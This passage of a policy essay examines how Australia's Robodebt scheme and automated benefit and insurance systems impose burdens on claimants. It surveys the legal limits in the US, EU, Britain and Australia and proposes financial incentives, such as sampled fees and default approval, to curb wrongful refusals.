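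In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement, which reflected evidence the royal commission had uncovered. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, and put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. According to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the payments are due before the end of 2026, and Parliament passed a law in September to exempt them from tax and from income tests for benefits.

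### Robodebt and the six kinds of evidence

The budget evidence suggests that the burden was intended but doesn't prove it. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from income matching. It made its early estimates before the pilots in which only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the first budget could not have relied on that response rate. After the pilots had begun, the government twice extended the scheme to more years of income, but officials could still have believed that the people who didn't reply owed the money. The scheme ultimately cost about A$971 million to run and wind up and, after savings, left the government A$565 million worse off, according to royal commission figures that the minister Bill Shorten quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

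Debt collectors' fees could explain how hard they chased people but not why officials chose averaging, because the collectors came in after the software had calculated a debt.

Robodebt treated errors unequally. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission describes the method, the software looked for fortnights in which average income was higher than the income a person reported. Averaging also understates income in some fortnights, but the method had no equivalent step to pay people more for those. The innocent explanation for this is that the scheme existed to recover overpayments. A stronger sign of unfairness is that Human Services treated a person's failure to respond as evidence of a debt.

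Officials also lowered the bar for pursuing a case. They planned 866,857 reviews covering three years of income, or about 289,000 for each year, more than 14 times as many as staff had been doing by hand. They assumed that most discrepancies were uncollected debts, although staff had probably already found most of the money by reviewing the worst cases first. The savings estimate came before the method was settled, and the anti-corruption investigators found that a senior manager had put unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver it. When the proposal stopped mentioning averaging, the estimate for those three years fell only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. It should have changed much more if the method had really changed. The small drop is some of the best evidence in the case because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

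The evidence of persistence is strong up to a point. Human Services had its sister department's legal objection before the launch and the pilot results before the full rollout in September 2016. After April 2017, an official could honestly point to the Ombudsman's approval, though not Wilson, who had misled the Ombudsman. The Goulburn Post reported the royal commission's finding that, near the end of the scheme, the minister Stuart Robert had defended the debts with statistics he knew could not be right. Robert says he worked hard to get legal advice and close the scheme.

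Internal documents show that Human Services employees deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online, and that the purpose of this particular burden was to save staff time. Missing documents can leave intent unclear. Human Services paid the consultancy PwC in full for a report it never received. The royal commission concluded that Campbell had told the firm not to deliver it, to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman. When the anti-corruption investigators asked PwC for any record of such an instruction, it produced eight documents, none of which contained one.

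The evidence proves that some officials concealed the legal problem and that others chose to make it hard to reach a person. It doesn't prove that anyone wanted innocent people to miss the letter and pay. The most likely explanation is that officials wanted the savings and avoided asking where they would come from.

### What software adds to the evidence

Automated systems make some kinds of intent easier to prove because they can log every change to a threshold. An agency that uses a language model to answer claimants also has to write instructions for it. An instruction to mention the right to appeal only if someone asks would be hard to explain innocently.

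Robodebt's software contained the averaging rule that the Cabinet proposal left out. An independent expert who compared the two would have found the contradiction without knowing what anyone intended. The royal commission recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available for this kind of scrutiny. It also wanted officials to document the assumptions behind their savings estimates, which would have made it easier to tell whether people dropping out was part of the plan. Direct evidence was so scarce that Commissioner Holmes had to reconstruct much of what happened from emails and briefing papers.

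Outsiders may never see such records if a private company holds them and treats its settings as trade secrets. A company may have a good commercial reason for secrecy, so secrecy alone is not evidence of bad intent. That reason is much weaker if the company refuses to show the settings even to a court-appointed expert who must keep them confidential.

A model trained on past refusals can serve a purpose that nobody involved has stated. Suppose reviewers refused 300 of 1,000 requests, and 100 of those refusals were wrong because a manager had pressed the reviewers to save money. A model that copies their decisions perfectly will score 100% when its developers test it against those decisions, and it will repeat the 100 wrongful refusals. The developers may never have met the manager and can honestly say that they aimed for accuracy. An investigator who looked only for a motive among the developers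 would find nothing. It would be more useful to ask whether anyone had compared the model's decisions with an independent review of the same requests, and what the institution did with the results.

### Motive or knowledge

One answer to these difficulties is to hold an institution responsible for a burden, whatever its officials wanted, if it knew that a check was removing many eligible people, had a workable way to prevent this, and failed to act within a reasonable time.

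This standard is useful in practice because people in an institution have different motives. In Robodebt, some officials lied, some sincerely believed the scheme was lawful, and the minister relied on advice. After the royal commission's 303 hours of hearings and another 35 days of private hearings, investigators still disagreed about what several of these people had believed. It was far easier to establish that the government had the legal warning and the pilot results before the full rollout. The government also had a workable alternative, because staff could have kept asking employers for pay records before claiming a debt. By this standard, the government was responsible from September 2016 at the latest.

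If a burden counts as deliberate only when motive can be proved, officials can also escape blame by writing nothing down. It matters little to someone paying back money they never owed whether officials designed the burden or only left it in place.

The main objection to treating knowledge and persistence as enough to show intent is that this standard would condemn ordinary checks. Every check loses some eligible people, and a competent agency knows this. An agency that asks for proof of income and loses one eligible person in a thousand would be as guilty as one that loses one in five. The standard could also penalize agencies for honesty, because an agency that counts the people it wrongly removes would have the knowledge needed to show intent, while one that never counted could plead ignorance.

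The reply to the second point is to hold an institution responsible for what it would have learned from a routine sample. Murphy's view that officials should have known about the problem with averaging follows the same reasoning, because anyone could see that casual workers don't earn the same amount every fortnight.

The first point is harder to answer. The standard has to include a judgment of proportion, which considers factors such as how many eligible people a check removes for each ineligible one and whether a gentler check would work nearly as well. Many cases will then be easy. Britain's pause on benefit advances delays a typical payment by a day, and few people would call that disproportionate. California's quarterly SNAP reports are a difficult case, because they removed more eligible households than ineligible ones but also improved targeting. People who agreed on all the facts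 could still reasonably disagree about whether the state should have kept the reports.

Knowledge is also a poor basis for punishing individuals. Most people judge someone who sets out to harm claimants more harshly than someone who foresees the harm and accepts it, and an official who trusted bad legal advice has done something different from one who hid good advice. Similarly, the anti-corruption investigators agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms but pointed out that serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption. Motive should matter when a court or employer decides whether to punish a person, but knowledge and persistence are enough reason to make an institution change a check and repay the people it harmed. Robodebt's refunds needed even less, because the government had to return the money once it admitted the debts had no legal basis, whatever anyone had intended.

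## Legal limits and better incentives

Most administrative burdens are legal, unlike the debts raised under Robodebt. So claimants need a rule that limits either how an institution decides or what it may put people through before it decides. Courts and legislatures have written many rules about decisions but far fewer about forms, waits and repeated checks.

### Rules about decisions

In the United States, the constitutional right to due process protects people who already receive a benefit. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a welfare office must offer a hearing before it stops someone's payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let Social Security stop a disability benefit first and hold the hearing afterward. Courts now weigh what the person could lose, how much a further safeguard would reduce errors, and what that safeguard would cost the government. Cheap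 software should make this test more favorable to claimants, because an agency in 1976 could object that explaining every decision in detail would take more staff, but a language model can now draft the letter for almost nothing.

Judges have applied due process to software. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge found that the formula Idaho used to set Medicaid budgets for people with developmental disabilities was too unreliable to be constitutional. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court let people sue the state for damages after the MiDAS system had accused them of fraud, which opened the way to their settlement.

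An agency can't escape responsibility by blaming its software. In 2025, staff of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gave ChatGPT descriptions of federal humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They used the answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants. In court, the government argued that the answers had only provided "context". *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that the judge rejected this argument in May 2026, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The cancellations were unconstitutional partly because they penalized disfavored ideas. The judge's reasoning about responsibility would also make a welfare agency answerable for a refusal drafted by a language model, but it wouldn't make a harsh refusal illegal.

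Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorizes or the person has explicitly agreed to. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Article 22 may therefore still apply when a clerk makes the final decision but simply follows a score.

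The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the change would abandon the article's basic structure, a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, because it left the change out. In October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks with the European Parliament come next, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

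American lawmakers have mostly relied on requiring a clinician to approve health insurers' refusals of care. A California law in force since January 2025 bars insurers from letting software alone refuse care as medically unnecessary, and several other states have similar laws. A 2023 federal rule for Medicare Advantage requires a physician or another suitable professional to review such refusals, and bars insurers from relying on a prediction that does not account for the patient's circumstances.

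None of these laws defines a review. In *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, the insurance law professor Schwarcz (2026) notes that they don't specify how long a reviewer must spend, what the reviewer must read, or whether an insurer may punish one who disagrees with the software. ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had approved more than 300,000 refusals in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months. Schwarcz thinks a review of 1.2 seconds might technically satisfy Medicare's rule.

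A stricter definition would be hard to write because a regulator can't observe whether someone is thinking. If the law sets a minimum time, reviewers can wait until it passes. If it requires them to open the file, they can open it without reading it. If it requires written reasons, a language model can write them. Testing reviewers on cases with the software's recommendation removed would be harder to fake.

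Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that an AI-written summary can suggest the answer before the reviewer has read anything else. They want insurers to attest that AI handles only straightforward approvals and that a professional assesses every complex request without an AI-prepared summary. They cite a 2024 survey of large insurers in which 37% used AI for prior authorization and fewer than a quarter told doctors when they had used it. An attestation would therefore provide new information, but a regulator would have to inspect the insurer's systems to verify it.

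### Rules about forms and waits

The main American law on forms is the Paperwork Reduction Act. If a federal agency skips the time estimate or the approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that the Act requires, it can't penalize anyone for ignoring the form. In its 2022 guidance, OMB added that it would assess agencies on how well they simplified their requests and reduced the effort of learning the rules. But the Act doesn't cover a private insurer's own forms, and Congress exempted the Medicare center that runs the WISeR pilot from the Act when the center tests new ways of paying for care. The Act therefore didn't require Medicare to estimate how long WISeR's paperwork would take doctors.

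Presidents can go further by executive order. *Reducing Administrative Burdens* (Moynihan and Hybschmann, 2025) describes a 2021 order in which President Biden told agencies to minimize "time taxes" on the public. The Department of Homeland Security then reported cutting 21 million hours of paperwork. That is encouraging, though hours spent on forms don't account for the people who gave up. Presidents can also revoke earlier orders. On the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked another of Biden's orders, which had told agencies to look for barriers in their programs as part of a policy on racial equity.

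In December 2024 Congress passed a more durable law, the Government Service Delivery Improvement Act, with support from both parties. It requires each agency to put a senior official in charge of service. Its reviews must consider burden and waiting times, but it sets no maximum for either.

Federal Medicaid rules impose a stronger duty, requiring a state to try to renew coverage from records it can already access before it sends the enrollee a form. In September 2023 CMS announced that software in about 30 states had been breaking this rule by checking whether a whole household could be renewed instead of checking each member. Children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents, so many children lost coverage even though the records showed they were eligible. States restored coverage to nearly 500,000 people. CMS could enforce this duty because it could compare what the software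 did with what the rule required, without judging whether anyone had given the matter enough thought.

Time limits are also easy to check, but they can backfire. SNAP gives states 30 days to decide an ordinary application, and Missouri programmed its software to refuse anyone who hadn't been interviewed by then. Since January 2026 Medicare Advantage insurers have had to answer routine prior authorization requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours, but they can meet these deadlines by refusing requests, as WISeR's contractors can.

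### The tenth document request

Suppose an insurer's software answers a request for an injection by asking for the doctor's notes, then for an older scan, then for a clearer copy of the scan. After the tenth message, the clinic gives up. The insurer never refused the injection, so no clinician has to sign a denial and the patient has nothing to appeal. A deadline for the decision helps only if the insurer can't restart it with each message.

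Public agencies can do much the same. A claimant who misses the last of ten requests gets a decision and can usually ask for a hearing, but the hearing is about whether the documents arrived. Article 22 probably doesn't cover the requests themselves, because a demand for a pay slip is hard to call a decision with significant effects. The Paperwork Reduction Act's regulations also exempt non-standard questions that clarify an earlier answer. That exemption made sense when a clerk had to write each question, but a language model can write a different question for every claimant without needing approval for any of them.

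### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering these earlier steps. It places its heaviest duties on uses of AI it classes as high-risk. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the entry on public benefits, which covers systems that assess eligibility or that grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk counts software that flags applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even if an official then makes the decision, because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension. It also counts software that ranks applications for income support when staff are short, since the ranking affects how long people wait. The Commission was still consulting on guidelines about these categories in June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), so the details may change.

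*Article 27* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they deploy it. *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk) gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part AI played in a decision that harms them. This right applies to decisions, so someone who is flagged and gives up before a decision is made may have no right to an explanation.

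The Act also has two large gaps. Its entry on health insurance covers pricing and risk assessment but, according to the Service Desk, not software that judges claims. A European insurer could therefore automate refusals as Cigna did without the Act treating the system as high-risk. The Act also defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its output, which probably excludes software that only applies a fixed rule, such as Missouri's 30-day cutoff or Robodebt's income averaging, although either could ruin a household's finances.

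These duties will not apply to benefit systems until December 2, 2027, 16 months later than first planned, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The European Union made the change in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. For systems that public authorities already use by December 2, 2027, the deadline is August 2, 2030, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. A fraud model that a welfare office introduced in 2025 could therefore run for five years before it had to comply. Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only postpones a law that demands too much of high-risk systems.

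### Britain and Australia

Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organizations make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell the person, let them respond and offer a human review on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so they will still matter for disability benefits. For other decisions, someone who has just lost a payment has the further burden of knowing about the review and asking for it. The law behind Britain's bank searches also requires an independent reviewer to report on the searches every year.

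Australian social security law treats a computer's decision as the department head's own, much as the American judge treated ChatGPT's answers, but this did not prevent Robodebt. The government accepted all the royal commission's recommendations, some only in principle. One was a general legal framework for automated decisions, and the government began consulting on it in late 2024. From December 10, 2026, a change to privacy law requires organizations to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with software. This could help a lawyer preparing a case, but few claimants will read a privacy policy to find out why their payment stopped.

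### Making the institution pay for mistakes

An institution that gains from a burden has a reason to look for a way around any rule against it. Lawmakers can also reduce the gain, so that fewer checks pass the break-even rule. In the earlier example, a yearly form costs $1 per person and causes three of 100 recipients to drop out, two of them eligible. Each recipient gets $1,200 a year. The table shows how different rules would change the result.

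| Rule | Agency's gain | Benefits eligible people lose | Recipients' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $3,500 | $2,400 | 100 hours |
| The agency pays each recipient $15 for the time | $2,000 | $2,400 | 100 hours |
| The agency reviews each closed case for $60 and restores eligible people with back pay | $920 | $0 | 100 hours |
| It also pays each wrongly removed person $500 | −$80 | $0 | 100 hours |
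| The agency checks wage records and sends no form | $1,100 | $0 | 0 hours |

Once the agency has to find and repay the eligible people it removed, it does better financially with the wage records than with the form, even with no penalty. The agency still saves the $1,200 it was paying to the one ineligible person, so the rule doesn't reward fraud. The rule does depend on an honest review, and the next few examples show how an institution might avoid one.

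American food assistance is moving in the opposite direction. Until now, states have saved nothing on SNAP benefits when people dropped out. Under the July 2025 budget law, states that pay the wrong amount too often must cover 5% to 15% of benefit costs from October 2027, though some with very high error rates can start later. A state paying 15% would save $180 a year for each person who loses a $1,200 annual benefit. States now pay 75% of administrative costs, so an eligibility check costing $60 per recipient would save that state money only if it removed more than a quarter of recipients. A $1 check would need to remove only more than one in 240.

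Congress had a fair reason to tie a state's share of the cost to its error rate, since states that pay for their mistakes should make fewer. But wrongful refusals don't count toward that rate. A similar charge for them would at least make states pay for both kinds of mistake.

### Deadlines, interest and fees

A deadline has more force if a claim is automatically approved when the institution misses it. Under a 2022 Michigan law, a prior authorization request counts as approved if the insurer doesn't answer in time. Delay then costs the insurer money instead of saving it. There is little evidence on the effects of such laws. Automatic approvals also have to reach the doctor, as Ohio's experience in WISeR showed.

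An insurer can avoid default approval by refusing on the last day or by asking a trivial question that stops the clock. The law could allow only one pause, require the insurer to list everything missing in a single message, and count a resubmission as part of the original request. Default approval is risky for new benefit claims because a fraudster could use software to submit thousands of applications and wait for some to go through. It is much safer for renewals, where the agency has already checked who the person is. If renewals were approved by default, Mary Holmes would have kept her food benefits until Missouri interviewed her.

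Interest on late payments compensates people but hardly deters delay. Medicare already pays interest when it takes more than 30 days to pay a complete bill. Even at 18% a year, the interest on a $2,000 treatment is only $48 after seven weeks.

A fee for wrongful refusals can be larger, but it would have to be very large if it applied only after a successful appeal. In the earlier example, an insurer gained $179,000 by wrongly refusing 100 treatments because only ten patients appealed. Removing that gain would require a fee of $17,900 per successful appeal, nearly nine times the price of the treatment. If a regulator instead estimated the number of wrongful refusals from a random sample and charged for all 100, a fee of $1,790 each would be enough. When Medicare's contractors find a high rate of errors in doctors' bills, they already use a sample to estimate overpayments across thousands of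 bills.

Insurers could avoid a fee on lost appeals by quietly approving strong cases before a ruling, so a random sample of refusals is again safer than counting appeals. The fee could also make insurers approve doubtful claims. A regulator could limit this by also sampling approvals and charging only for refusals that had no reasonable basis.

### Who gets paid and who gets checked

A ban on paying reviewers for refusals removes the most obvious motive for wrongful ones. Medicare's earlier advance approval programs reduced spending without paying contractors a share of the savings, so review can work without that incentive. But if only refusals need a clinician, a company on a flat fee saves money by approving everything, including fraudulent requests. It would be fairer to pay the same amount for every decision and deduct for wrongful approvals and refusals found in a random sample. The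 ban would also have to cover threats to employees' jobs. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth that Schwarcz describes, plaintiffs allege that the company disciplined or fired employees who departed from a model's predicted length of stay.

Lawmakers could also require institutions to re-review a random sample of refusals and publish the results. The inspector general reviewed a one-off sample of Medicare Advantage refusals and found causes that a company could fix, such as badly programmed software. Publication alone seems to be a weak incentive, because SNAP's national rate of faulty refusals and terminations nearly doubled while states were regularly reviewing cases and reporting the rate. An institution that runs its own reviews can define errors narrowly, so outsiders should choose the sample and the standard. Reviewing a sample of approvals as well would show how much fraud the institution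 was missing.

A cap on checks per claimant reduces the burden but doesn't change what the institution gains from each person who drops out. Federal rules limited Medicaid renewals for most adults under 65 to one a year, until Congress required two for many of them. With fewer checks, a program takes longer to find people who are no longer eligible. Suppose one of 100 recipients becomes ineligible at some point in the year and receives $100 a month. A yearly check would catch this after six months on average and a half-yearly check after three, so checking only once a year would cost the program an extra $300. But a second check would take each of the 100 recipients an hour, worth $1,500 in total at the earlier rate, even if nobody dropped out.

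An agency could meet a cap on the number of checks by sending one long form, like the 14-page letter that Britain's tax authority sent to parents, so the cap should also limit the hours people spend on checks. It should exempt checks prompted by specific evidence, such as a tip or a mismatch in wage records, because otherwise someone who had just passed a check could cheat safely until the next one. The agency would have to record the evidence each time, or it would end up using the exemption for most checks.

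Exempting reliable doctors from prior authorization also reduces burden, but it is hard to tell which doctors are reliable. Suppose reviewers made no mistakes and a doctor made ten requests under WISeR's rule. A doctor whose requests deserve approval 95% of the time would miss the 90% approval rate needed for exemption about 9% of the time by chance. One whose requests deserve approval only 85% of the time would reach it 54% of the time. Requiring 50 requests would separate the two better, but small clinics might never qualify. A dishonest doctor could also build a good record with routine requests and then bill for unnecessary services, so exempt doctors still need occasional random checks.

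*AI Cannot Fix a Broken Claims Paradigm* (Berenji et al., 2026) proposes charging insurers for the administrative burden they impose. An insurer would have to state exactly which data it needs to pay a claim, and the doctor's record system would send them once. The company that runs the record system would charge the insurer each time the insurer changed its rules, and the doctor's office could charge by the amount of data, perhaps a penny per kilobyte. Repeated requests and unnecessary scans would then cost the insurer money. The proposal has not been tested in a trial. A rich insurer might simply pay the charges, and an insurer could still refuse a claim after receiving all the data. But insurers would still review claims, so fraud control need not suffer, and the standard requests would make it easier to compare insurers.

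### Suing for bad faith

An insurer that loses under ordinary contract law generally pays only what it already owed, as it does on appeal. Most American states correct this by letting customers sue for bad faith, which can bring damages beyond the original claim. Customers usually must show that the insurer refused a claim it clearly owed, and in many states also that it knew this or recklessly ignored it. One homeowner won $1.5 million from Travelers, which had accused him of burning down his house although a fire official had concluded that the fire was accidental. In the example of 100 refused treatments, a single verdict of $200,000 would wipe out the insurer's whole gain, so this remedy can work even if almost nobody sues.

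Bad-faith law has done little about burdens themselves. In nearly every state, with Washington among the few exceptions, the customer must first show that the insurer was wrong to refuse the claim, however badly it handled it. Schwarcz wants courts to treat refusals by software without meaningful human review as strong evidence of bad faith. People value being heard by someone who can respond, so on this view, a refusal that nobody considered harms them even if it was correct. Some people say that AI makes them feel understood, but Schwarcz replies that someone who chats with an AI for support controls the outcome, while an insurer imposes one.

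This approach would make group lawsuits easier because whether doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each file is the same question for every patient, while medical need varies from case to case. An insurer might respond by having reviewers wait longer and letting a model write their notes, and a court could need years of evidence to discover this.

The law also gives little protection to the people most exposed to automated refusals. More than 150 million Americans get health coverage through employers under ERISA, a federal law. ERISA blocks state bad-faith claims and lets patients recover only the benefits they were due, and Congress would have to change these limits.

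### The case against these limits

Almost every remedy here would reduce savings, some of which come from refusing things an institution shouldn't pay for. Schwarcz accepts that bad-faith law raises the cost of insurance, and higher premiums are a burden for people who never have a claim refused. An insurer that fears a large verdict may also pay a suspicious claim rather than risk investigating it. These are good reasons to keep penalties proportionate. But higher costs don't show that the law has gone too far, because costs also rise when insurers start paying claims they had wrongly refused.

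Human review can also make decisions worse. Schwarcz cites a 2024 analysis of many experiments which found that people working with AI often did worse than the AI alone, partly because they overruled correct answers. If the software is more accurate than the reviewer, requiring the reviewer's signature could raise costs, delay decisions and cause more wrongful refusals. This is a serious objection to requiring a person for every decision, but the physicians' reviews in Texas suggest it is weaker for refusals in prior authorization.

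Some rules also restrict automation that helps claimants. Read literally, Article 22 covers automatic approvals as well as refusals, so an agency may need a specific law before it can award benefits automatically. A better rule would let software approve claims on its own but require a person to decide any refusal. Schwarcz reports that the insurer Lemonade works roughly this way, and Mello and colleagues recommend something similar. Fraudsters would try to learn what the software approves, so the agency would have to check a sample of approvals and limit how much it pays without a review.

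The AI Act leaves room for useful tools. The Service Desk exempts software that translates applications or summarizes medical reports for an official who checks them, and software that suggests services and fills in forms. But an agency that finds the Act's duties for a fraud model too demanding could replace the model with a crude fixed rule, which the Act probably doesn't cover. The rule might flag more honest people, and nobody would have to assess its effect on their rights.
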